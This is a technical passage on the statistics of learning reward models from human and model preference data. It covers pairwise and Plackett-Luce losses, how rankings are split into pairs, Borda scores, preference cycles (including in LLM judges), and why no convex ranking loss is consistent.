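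### Large and small gaps

Ordering two responses reliably takes more comparisons when the gap between their true utilities, or margin, is smaller. With a gap of 1, annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 comparisons is right about 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, they prefer it only 52.5% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 1,100 comparisons, 100 times as many.

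When the utility gap between two responses is large, it is easy to tell which response is better but hard to measure the gap. With a gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons. After 100 comparisons, there is a roughly even chance that it has never won, in which case the fitted gap is infinite.

Pukdee and colleagues combine margins and connectivity in one bound on accuracy. Their measure of connectivity is low if two scoring models can nearly agree on the training comparisons while still scoring the test responses very differently. They fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

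| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy is higher on SHP than on the first two datasets despite SHP's smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and does no worse, so connectivity is only a rough guide to accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

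Convergence can be slow even when the assumptions hold. In a simulation where a known utility generated all the comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues increased the dataset from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, and the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Complete rankings

If annotators rank all the responses and the Plackett-Luce model holds, maximum likelihood recovers the utilities. It is less obvious that InstructGPT's all-pairs method also recovers them, because the pairs aren't independent. Ranking A over B and B over C implies ranking A over C.

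Hajek and colleagues use an equivalent description of Plackett-Luce that shows why this works. Each response has an independent random arrival time, exponentially distributed with mean exp(−utility), and the annotator ranks the responses in order of arrival. Whether A arrives before B doesn't depend on the other responses, so in a complete ranking, A comes before B with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The average logistic loss depends only on these pairwise probabilities, and the dependence between pairs affects only how quickly the estimate converges.

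Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true utilities, and that the full likelihood has the lower variance in the long run. For responses of equal utility, the standard variance formulas give the cost of splitting:

| Responses per ranking | Extra variance from using all pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 9 | 14% |

A developer who uses all pairs of nine responses thus needs about 14% more rankings for the same precision. That increase is modest, and all-pairs splitting has an advantage if the noise isn't Gumbel. Zhao and Xia prove that with normally distributed noise, it is the only consistent way to split complete rankings, provided that the loss uses the pairwise formula for normal noise instead of the logistic one.

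Discarding most of the pairs increases the error much more. Hajek and colleagues simulated rankings of 1,024 items and compared estimates from the whole rankings with estimates from the same rankings split into pairs that share no items. The squared error was about four times as large with the separate pairs when all the utilities were equal, and about six times as large when the utilities ranged from −2 to 2.

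Longer rankings also give more information per response read. When utilities are equal, Hajek and colleagues' formula puts the lowest possible squared error at 4 units for pairs, 2.1 for rankings of four and 1.5 for rankings of nine. Published guarantees don't always reflect this advantage. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the full likelihood grows with the square of the number of responses, which they attribute to a loose analysis. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* criticises several earlier guarantees on the same grounds.

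A developer may also keep only the top choice from each ranking. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that estimates from the top choices, the full likelihood and the all-pairs method are all consistent if the comparisons are well enough connected.

### Which pairs may one keep?

Give A, B and C the Plackett-Luce weights 4, 2 and 1, where a weight is exp(utility). The true odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C. The six rankings have these probabilities, in 105ths:

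| Ranking | Probability × 105 |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

We first pair the best response in each ranking with a random other one. A comes first in 60 of 105 rankings, and half of those give the pair A over B, for 30 pairs. B comes first in 30, and half of those give B over A, for 15 pairs. The odds of A over B are therefore 30 to 15, or 2, which is correct. The same calculation gives 15 to 7.5 for B over C and 30 to 7.5 for A over C, which match the true odds of 2 and 4.

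Now pair the best with the worst. A is first and B last only in the ranking A, C, B, with probability 20. The reverse happens only in B, C, A, with probability 6. The other choices in this table follow in the same way:

| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best against random other | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 | 2.4 | 8 |
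| Neighbours in the ranking | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |

The best-against-worst numbers have a simple interpretation. The odds that A is ranked first are 4 to 3, or 1.33. For B they are 2 to 5, or 0.4, and for C 1 to 6, or 0.17. Dividing 1.33 by 0.4 gives 3.33, and the other two entries are ratios of the same kind. In symbols, if the weights are a, b and c, the chance of A first and B last is a/(a + b + c) × c/(b + c). Dividing by the chance of the reverse gives:

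a(a + c) / (b(b + c)) = (a/(b + c)) / (b/(a + c))

The right-hand side is A's odds of being first divided by B's.

The fit preserves the order of the responses, because one with a higher utility has higher odds of being first, but it doesn't preserve the gaps between them. The true utilities of A and B differ by 0.69, as do those of B and C, while the fitted gaps are 1.20 and 0.88. Changing the unit can't correct this, because equal gaps have become unequal. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, reinforcement learning gives them probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14% with the true utilities, and 70%, 21% and 9% with the best-against-worst scores.

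This error is also hard to detect. The loop condition holds exactly (3.33 × 2.4 = 8), so a Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly but with the wrong utilities. The error from using neighbouring pairs is easier to detect, because 1.72 × 1.84 is 3.17 rather than the 2.75 the loop condition requires.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, identified classes of consistent and inconsistent splittings of this kind. Zhao and Xia give the exact rule for the logistic loss under Plackett-Luce: if the loss compares a position in the ranking with any lower position, it must compare it with all lower positions, at equal weight. This matches the model, in which the response at each position is chosen from all those remaining. Pairing the best response with a random other one satisfies the rule on average, but pairing it with the worst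 doesn't, because which response comes last depends on the weights of all the others.

### Partial rankings

The same problem arises when annotators leave some responses unordered. Suppose they report only which of the three responses is worst. If they name C, we learn that A and B are both better than C. GraphDPO, from the previous section, trains on exactly those two comparisons.

With weights 4, 2 and 1, C is worst with probability 64/105, B with 30/105 and A with 11/105. If each pair records another response as preferred to the worst one, A over C and C over A appear in the ratio 64 to 11, or 5.8, when the true odds are 4. The odds of A over B come out as 2.7 and those of B over C as 2.1, when both should be 2. Every recorded pair agrees with the annotator's own ranking, but the fit still converges to the wrong utilities. If the same annotators had named the best response instead, comparing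 it with both others would have given the correct odds of 4, 2 and 2. The Plackett-Luce model fills a ranking from the top down, so a response's probability of being best is proportional to its weight, but its probability of being worst is not inversely proportional to it.

Khetan and Oh describe which pairs are safe, building on *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014). A response is a *separator* if we know whether each other response ranks above or below it, and at least one ranks below. We may compare each separator with every response below it, giving those pairs equal weight, and must drop all other pairs. In their six-item example, 13 pairs follow from the partial ranking, but it has only two separators and six safe pairs. When annotators report only the worst response, there is no separator, so no pair is safe.

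The alternative is the exact Plackett-Luce sum from the previous section. Khetan and Oh reject it as too slow for long lists, but it is usually fast enough for the short lists that annotators of language models see, so there is less reason to discard pairs or accept the bias.

Both remedies assume that the pattern of missing comparisons is fixed in advance. Khetan and Oh state explicitly that the developer decides what to ask and only the answers are random. An annotator who leaves two responses tied because they seem about equally good violates this assumption. Her tie is evidence that the two responses have similar utilities, and neither method uses it.

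## What scores do the losses settle on when no single utility fits?

Training produces scores even when no utility fits the preferences. With the logistic loss on pairs, these scores come from the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preference probabilities have the smallest average mismatch with the true ones. Pairs that annotators compare often count for more in that average, so when no utility fits, the choice of pairs affects the scores even with unlimited data.

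Pukdee and colleagues tested this by repeating their simulation with altered preference probabilities. No utility fitted the altered probabilities, but the closest one stayed the same. As the dataset grew, the error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, at least as low as with the unaltered data. The error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 with the unaltered data. Convergence of the scores is therefore not evidence that a utility fits.

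### Matching the number of wins

At the minimum, raising or lowering any one score slightly makes no difference to the loss. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted preference probability minus the true one. Write n for how often annotators compare a pair, P for the true probability and Q for the model's. With three responses, the condition for A is:

n(A,B) × (Q(A over B) − P(A over B)) + n(A,C) × (Q(A over C) − P(A over C)) = 0

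In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, though it may be wrong about every individual pair.

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the n's cancel. Each response's predicted win probabilities then add up to the same total as its true ones, and that total is its Borda score times the number of other responses. Suppose the model scores A above B. It then gives A a better chance than B of beating every other response, and a better than even chance of beating B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its Borda score. The logistic loss thus sorts responses by Borda score. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give a similar proof in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and credit the result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

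When every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fit depends only on the Borda scores. If annotators choose at random, every response has a Borda score of 0.5. The same is true if they split into two equal camps with opposite rankings, so the fit gives all responses equal scores in both cases.

A Borda score depends on which other responses are in the comparison. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority puts blue first, but red has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to green. The scores are 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. The logistic loss therefore ranks red first, but it would rank blue first if green were removed.

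Blue also comes first if the annotators compare it with red more than twice as often as they compare the other pairs. If the ratio is exactly two, red and blue tie. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) likewise warns that leaderboards ranking language models by Bradley-Terry scores may not match Borda when some pairs are compared more often than others.

### Cycles

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, every response has a Borda score of 0.5, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as for guessing, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.61.

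Now suppose that annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs. C wins 70% of its comparisons with A and 30% of those with B, which add up to 100%, so its score must lie exactly halfway between theirs. Call the scores x for A, 0 for C and −x for B. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the condition for A becomes:

10 × (σ(2x) − 0.7) + (σ(x) − 0.3) = 0

The solution is x ≈ 0.36, so the scores are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B.

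| Comparison | True | Predicted, even comparisons | Predicted, mostly A against B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

The order A, C, B comes entirely from the sampling, and it contradicts two of the three majorities. If annotators had mostly compared B with C, the order would have been B, A, C, and if they had mostly compared C with A, it would have been C, B, A. A developer can therefore put any of the three responses first without changing anyone's preferences. Sampling can also skew the order by accident, for example in a knockout tournament, where successful responses are compared more often.

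### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

A preference cycle is an extreme case. Most preferences that no utility fits are partly consistent with a ranking and partly cyclic. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, separate the two. They start with a number for each pair, such as the log-odds, and find the scores whose differences come closest to those numbers by least squares. The differences are the score part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. (Combinatorial Hodge theory is a discrete version of the mathematics that splits a flow into a part running downhill and a part going round in circles.)

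If all pairs have equal weight, the calculation is short. A response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. With three responses, the cyclic part on each pair is a third of the sum of log-odds around the loop. For the two-camp example, in which 52% rank A over B over C and 48% the reverse, this gives:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
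| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| B over C | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| C over A | −0.080 | −0.107 | 0.027 |

The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total. The score part accounts for 89% of that total here, but none of it for the 70–30 cycle. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to check the ranking's reliability. They argue that if the cyclic part is large, the data don't support any reasonable overall ranking.

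The effect of cycles on the scores also depends on where they occur. In one illustration, food lovers have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The scores separate the groups reliably, and only the order within each group is arbitrary. Gaps in the data can also hide cycles. If annotators skip some pairs, every triangle of comparisons may be consistent while a loop of six responses is not. The comparisons in typical reward-modelling data form no loops, so a developer can't measure the cyclic part of the preferences at all.

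When no utility fits, the "closest" one depends on how the loss measures distance, so the logistic loss doesn't always recover the score part. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that with win-loss data, the two can differ even when the set of comparisons is complete and balanced. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss scores B about 0.20 above A. Least squares on the log-odds, the method that *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses to obtain Bradley-Terry-like scores, puts A 0.53 above B. The results differ because log-odds grow steeply near certainty. Winning 99% of the time instead of 90% more than doubles A's log-odds against C, from 2.2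 to 4.6, but adds little to its Borda score.

Fitting score differences to the preference probabilities minus 1/2 by least squares gives the Borda order. IPO's squared loss does this when all pairs appear equally often and the scores can take any value.

No set of scores can represent the cyclic part of the preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that can represent it because they give each response a vector instead of a single number. Game-theoretic training methods can then use the pairwise preferences directly.

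### The two-camp example under each loss

In the two-camp example, the cyclic part of the majority preferences is small, but different losses still score different responses highest. The table sets B's score to 0 wherever it is finite.

| Loss | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, all pairs | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | A, B, C |
| Squared, all pairs | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | A, B, C |
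| Hinge, all pairs | 1 above C | anywhere from C to A | 1 below A | A above C |
| Plackett-Luce | −0.28 | 0 | −0.41 | B, A, C |
| Plackett-Luce, worst to best | 0.41 | 0 | 0.28 | A, C, B |
| Best-of-three softmax | 0.08 above C | −∞ | 0.08 below A | A, C, B |
| Logistic, best against random other | 0.08 above C | −∞ | 0.08 below A | A, C, B |
| Logistic, best against worst | 0.08 above C | none | 0.08 below A | A, C |

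With all pairs, the logistic loss ranks A, B and C by their Borda scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Its scores imply that 51.3% prefer A to B, 51.3% prefer B to C and 52.7% prefer A to C, but the true figure is 52% for each pair. Comparing some pairs more often than others can't change this order, though it can in the 70–30 cycle. The hinge loss also puts A above C, but by a full point, which makes a near-tie look like a clear preference.

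Plackett-Luce gives the compromise response B the highest score, although no annotator ranks it first. B never wins the first stage of a ranking but always wins the second, so it wins 1 stage per ranking, while A wins 0.52 and C wins 0.48 on average. If the scores were equal, the model would predict 0.83 for B, 0.57 for A and 0.59 for C. B wins more often than predicted and the other two less often, so training raises B's score.

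With an even split between the camps, there is an exact solution. Let A and C have weight 1 and B weight b, where a weight is again exp(utility). A wins half a stage per ranking. The model gives it a chance of 1/(2 + b) in the first stage and, in the half of the rankings where it reaches the second, 1/(1 + b). Setting the two totals equal gives:

1/2 = 1/(2 + b) + 1/2 × 1/(1 + b)

This simplifies to b² = 2, so B's weight is √2, or about 1.41 times that of the others.

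The best-of-three softmax uses only the first choices. B is never the first choice, so its score falls for as long as training continues. Pairing the best response with another chosen at random has the same effect, since B appears only as a loser. Pairing the best response with the worst leaves B out.

These differences carry through to the trained language model. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, reinforcement learning gives B a probability of 33% with the all-pairs logistic scores, 41% with Plackett-Luce, 26% with Plackett-Luce from worst to best, and 0% with best-of-three.

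If the Plackett-Luce model were true, the all-pairs logistic loss, the Plackett-Luce loss and the best-of-three softmax would all converge to the same utilities. A developer with full rankings can test this model by fitting scores to the same data with two of these losses. If the scores still differ clearly with plenty of data, the Plackett-Luce model is wrong.

### Rankings from the top and from the bottom

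The two Plackett-Luce rows use the same rankings, but the second treats each ranking as a series of choices of the worst remaining response. B is first in one row and last in the other.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, after whom the model is partly named, proved that it isn't reversible. If people rank responses by repeatedly choosing the best with fixed weights, then repeatedly choosing the worst with fixed weights can't produce the same ranking probabilities, unless all the weights are equal.

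Three responses with weights a, b and c are enough to show it. From the top down, the ranking A, B, C has probability:

a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)

For the bottom-up model to give the same pairwise preferences, a response's chance of being the worst must be proportional to 1 divided by its weight. The same ranking then has probability:

ab/(ab + bc + ca) × a/(a + b)

The two probabilities are equal only if b² = ac. Rankings with A in the middle require a² = bc, and those with C in the middle require c² = ab. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c. With the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the previous section, the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.19 from the top down and 0.23 from the bottom up.

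Plackett-Luce treats ranking from best to worst differently from ranking from worst to best, because its Gumbel noise is skewed and changes shape when we reverse its sign. Thurstone's model treats both directions alike because its normal noise is symmetric. So does the all-pairs logistic loss, since reversing every ranking just reverses the sign of every score. This is an advantage when the developer doesn't know whether annotators pick out the best response first or start by rejecting the worst.

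Plackett-Luce also relies on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A rather than B don't depend on the other options. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a related property with two Llama-3 models as judges. The models ranked A and B with a third response, then with a different third response. Swapping the third response reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the third response's position in the list.

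### How common are cycles in human judgements?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators ranked responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle would approach 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real annotators agree with each other more than random rankers would.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images from four generators. Five designers judged all six pairs for each prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21.1% for five random raters. In samples of the same size from other datasets, they found cycles in 6.0% of cases for photo-style images, 10.7% for sushi and 14.6% for films.

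Some of these cycles probably arose by chance. Nearly half of the designers' majorities were three votes to two, and a larger panel might have reversed many of them. The designers' cycle rate was significantly below the random rate for only four of the nine criteria, although other measures of agreement ruled out random rating for all nine.

The low cycle rates don't rule out factions with incompatible tastes among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues also conclude that they do. The two-camp example consists entirely of two opposed factions, yet any five annotators drawn from it produce a majority without a cycle. Factions create cycles only if their rankings combine in particular ways, as those of the three equal groups in the first section do.

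The data contain no cycles within a single designer's choices, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed inconsistencies before anyone could count them. The lack of cycles may therefore be weak evidence that individuals have coherent preferences.

### Cycles in model judges

Language models now often make the comparisons, and their consistency is easier to measure. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers to the general instructions in AlpacaEval, showing each pair in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used eight summaries of each of 30 documents. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

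| Source | Judge | Intransitive cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama-3 70B | 7.6% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama-3 8B | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges, on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |

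Even a low rate of cycles per triple can affect many prompts. Eight summaries contain 56 triples, and Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. In the worst document, 30% of triples formed cycles. Ranking methods designed to remove cycles didn't consistently match human ratings better than simple win rates did.

These judges are well behind current models, and more capable models tend to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option is in a particular place, explains part of this correlation. Without the models with strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also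 finds that larger judges within a model family generally produce fewer intransitive results.

Many cycles seem to involve responses of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three answers came from models of similar strength, though GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern. One small judge in *Pair Difficulty Matters* was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, but its judgements of distant pairs were enough to produce a ranking about as good as those of much more consistent judges. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles between models disappeared.

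Cycles may also come from mixing several coherent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can reflect competing sets of preferences, each internally consistent. In that case, a cycle in the pooled choices needn't mean the model is answering at random.

Counting cycles understates how often Bradley-Terry fails, because preferences without cycles can still violate the model. Suppose A is preferred to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also be preferred to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A be preferred to C at least as often as A is to B and as B is to C. Okahara and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry implies the strong form. But the strong form doesn't guarantee that Bradley-Terry fits, because the two-camp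 example satisfies it and no utility fits that example exactly.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured both forms for JEV, a model tested on replications of political science studies. JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples, or 0.8%, were cycles. In a set of 11,841 triples, the weak form held in 98% and the strong form in 80%. A single set of scores could therefore reproduce the direction of nearly all of JEV's preferences between pairs, but no Bradley-Terry utility could match the strengths of those preferences in the fifth of the triples where the strong form failed.

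## Does a pairwise loss find the ordering that agrees with most comparisons?

When no utility fits the preferences, a developer may still be content to find the ordering of the responses that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Her target loss is then the pairwise disagreement, but minimizing the usual pairwise losses can fail to find that ordering.

The coloured items from the previous section show that a pairwise loss can miss the ordering that agrees with most comparisons. The five people's rankings contain 15 comparisons, and the ordering blue, red, green contradicts four of them. The logistic loss produces red, blue, green, which contradicts five.

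### One pair is easy, three are not

With a single pair, almost any sensible loss works. Suppose a share p of annotators, more than half, prefers A to B. Let φ(d) be the loss on a comparison when the preferred response leads by d. If A leads B by d, the expected loss is:

p φ(d) + (1 − p) φ(−d)

Suppose A is preferred to B with probability p > 1/2, and let d be A's score minus B's. With a pairwise loss φ, the expected loss has slope (2p − 1) φ′(0) at d = 0. The logistic and hinge losses both have a negative slope at zero, so the expected loss falls as A's score rises above B's. If φ is also convex, the minimum must place A above B. Duchi and colleagues take this condition from earlier work on classification, where a convex loss is consistent if its slope at zero is negative.

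Three responses have three score gaps, but any two determine the third. Raising red's score changes its gaps to both blue and green. Red loses to blue by only three votes to two but beats green five to nothing, so a high score for red greatly lowers the pairwise loss, even if it wrongly places red above blue. That mistake adds little to the pairwise loss, but the target loss counts it in full.

### Failure in the low-noise case

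Finding the ordering that agrees with the most comparisons can be hard for any method. Duchi and colleagues show that minimising pairwise disagreement is NP-hard by relating it to feedback arc set, the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no cycles remain. If each arrow is a preference, the arrows to remove are the comparisons that the best ordering contradicts. Computers can minimise most convex losses efficiently. If minimising such a loss always gave the best ordering, computers could solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

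This matters less for the short lists that annotators see, because a computer can try all 362,880 orderings of nine responses. More surprisingly, common pairwise losses fail to find the best ordering even when it is obvious.

Define A's *net lead* over B as the number of comparisons A wins against B minus the number it loses. Duchi and colleagues call the data *low-noise* if, whenever A has a net lead over B and B has one over C, A's lead over C is at least the sum of the other two. There can then be no cycles, and sorting by majority preference gives the best ordering. Here is an example that just satisfies the condition:

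| Pair | Result | Net lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 2 |
| B against C | 10 to 0 | 10 |
| A against C | 506 to 494 | 12 |

The best ordering is A, B, C, which contradicts 49 + 0 + 494 = 543 comparisons. But minimizing the logistic loss gives scores of 0.18 for B, 0.04 for A and 0 for C. The resulting ordering of B, A, C contradicts 545.

If all three scores are equal, the model predicts that each response wins half its comparisons, which is 550 of 1,100 for A and 55 of 110 for B. They actually won 557 and 59, so both scores must rise. A small rise in A's score is enough to add seven predicted wins because A is in so many comparisons. B is in far fewer, so its score has to rise much further to add four, and it overtakes A's.

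The wrong order arises because annotators compared some pairs more often than others. If they compared each pair 100 times, with the same net leads of 2, 10 and 12, the results would be 51 to 49, 55 to 45 and 56 to 44. The fitted scores would then be 0.24 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, which is the right order.

This holds for all low-noise data with equal counts. The logistic loss then sorts by Borda score, as the previous section showed, and a response's Borda score rises with the sum of its net leads. Write L(A,B) for A's lead over B. The sum for A minus the sum for B is:

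2L(A,B) + L(A,C) − L(B,C)

Low noise means that L(A,C) is at least L(A,B) + L(B,C), so the difference is at least 3L(A,B), which is positive. The same argument puts B above C, and it extends to any number of responses.

Even with equal counts, the logistic loss can still miss the best ordering when the data isn't low-noise. If annotators compared each pair equally often but kept the percentages of the first table (51%, 100% and 50.6%), the loss would still put B first, although the best ordering would still be A, B, C. A's lead over C would then be far too small for the data to count as low-noise. The loss fails in the same way on the coloured items. A developer who collects full rankings, and so gets every pair equally often, avoids the failure in the table but not the one with the coloured items.

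Duchi and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the logistic loss to every loss that adds up a convex function of the score gaps, however the loss weights stronger preferences. It also affects losses with a margin, such as the hinge loss. One of their counterexamples amounts to 100 comparisons: A beats B in 25, B beats C in one, A beats C in 50, and C beats A in 24. The net leads are 25, 1 and 26, so the data are low-noise and the best ordering is A, B, C.

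Here the logistic loss gives A 0.79, C 0 and B −2.47. B ends up last, although the only annotator who compared it with C preferred it. If B were above C, that single comparison could push B up by at most 0.5. To balance that, each of the 25 comparisons with A could push B down by at most 0.02, which would require A to lead B by at least 3.9. But A leads C by only about 0.8, so B cannot be that far below A and still be above C. The hinge loss with a margin of 1 does slightly better and ties B with C.

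Duchi and colleagues expected any reasonable method to succeed under this "low-noise" condition. The name is somewhat misleading, because data from a perfect Bradley-Terry model violate the condition if annotators compare every pair equally often. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the first response leads the second by a net 46 per 100 comparisons, and the second leads the third by 46. The first leads the third by only 76, which is less than the sum of the other two leads, 92. The logistic loss still gets such data exactly right. Violating the condition therefore doesn't mean that a loss will go wrong, and the theorems don't establish how often it will. The mistakes can also be tiny. In the first table, the wrong ordering contradicts only two more comparisons than the best one, out of 1,110.

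### Why no convex loss on scores is consistent

Duchi and colleagues ruled out particular kinds of loss but left open whether another kind might work. In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss on scores is consistent for pairwise disagreement. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two sets of scores is never higher than the average of its values at each set. The logistic, hinge, squared and Plackett-Luce losses are all convex. The proof also covers listwise losses, because it allows the loss to use everything an annotator reports at once.

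The proof needs only three responses. Take 100 annotators. Of these, 25 rank A over B over C, and the other 75 report only that they prefer C to A. The six orderings contradict these numbers of comparisons:

| Ordering | Comparisons contradicted |
| --- | --- |
| B, C, A | 50 |
| C, A, B | 50 |
| A, B, C | 75 |
| C, B, A | 75 |
| A, C, B | 100 |
| B, A, C | 100 |

Two very different orderings (B, C, A and C, A, B) tie for best. If some convex loss is consistent, each ordering must be given by scores whose loss is close to the minimum. Adding a small group of annotators with suitable judgements makes B, C, A the only best ordering. Because the loss is consistent, scores close to the minimum for this larger population must sort the responses as B, C, A. If the added group is small enough, the loss hardly changes, so the same scores are also close to the minimum for the original 100 annotators.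 The same argument works for C, A, B.

Because the loss is convex, every set of scores on a straight line between one of the first kind and one of the second also has a loss close to the minimum. Along that line, B starts above A and ends below it, so the two must tie at some point. A sorting rule that breaks ties at random can then produce either order of A and B, with C above both, below both, or tied with them. If C is above, the possible orderings are C, A, B and C, B, A, and the second contradicts 75 comparisons. If C is below, neither ordering is among the best two. In every case, scores with a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum can produce an ordering that isn't the best, which contradicts consistency.

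The logistic loss scores C at 0.23, B at 0 and A at −0.23. The resulting ordering, C then B then A, is a compromise between the two best orderings, but it contradicts 75 comparisons instead of 50.

The majorities in this example form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The theorem therefore rules out a convex loss that works for every population, but not one that works whenever there are no cycles. It also doesn't apply to non-convex losses, such as LiPO-λ, whose weights depend on the current ranking. Calauzènes and colleagues suggest exploring non-convex losses, though training on them may get stuck in a poor local minimum. Other ranking targets do have consistent convex losses, which the next section covers.

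### One number per pair

Another way to avoid the theorem is to stop using one score per response. In *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) examine how many numbers a model must output for some convex loss to be consistent, if the developer may use any rule to turn those numbers into an ordering. For pairwise disagreement among r responses, they prove that r(r − 1)/2 numbers are enough and at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2 are necessary.

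| Responses | Scores | Numbers needed, at least | Numbers that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 34 | 36 |

With five or more responses, the bound excludes a method that outputs one number per response and then does something other than sort, but with three or four it doesn't. The upper figure is the number of pairs, and Ramaswamy and Agarwal conclude that a consistent convex method must in effect estimate the strength of preference for every pair. Intuitively, an ordering's disagreement depends on the net lead in each pair. When all the leads are near zero, every ordering is almost equally good, and a small change in any one lead can change which is best. A model that merged some of the leads into fewer numbers would miss some of those changes.

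A developer can estimate all these numbers with the least-squares method in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2018), which learns one value per pair from data in which each item has a relevance grade. The method is consistent, and its error bound contains a factor that grows only in proportion to the number of items, although the number of possible orderings grows much faster. But turning the pair values into an ordering is still the feedback arc set problem, so the hard computation moves from training to producing the ranking.

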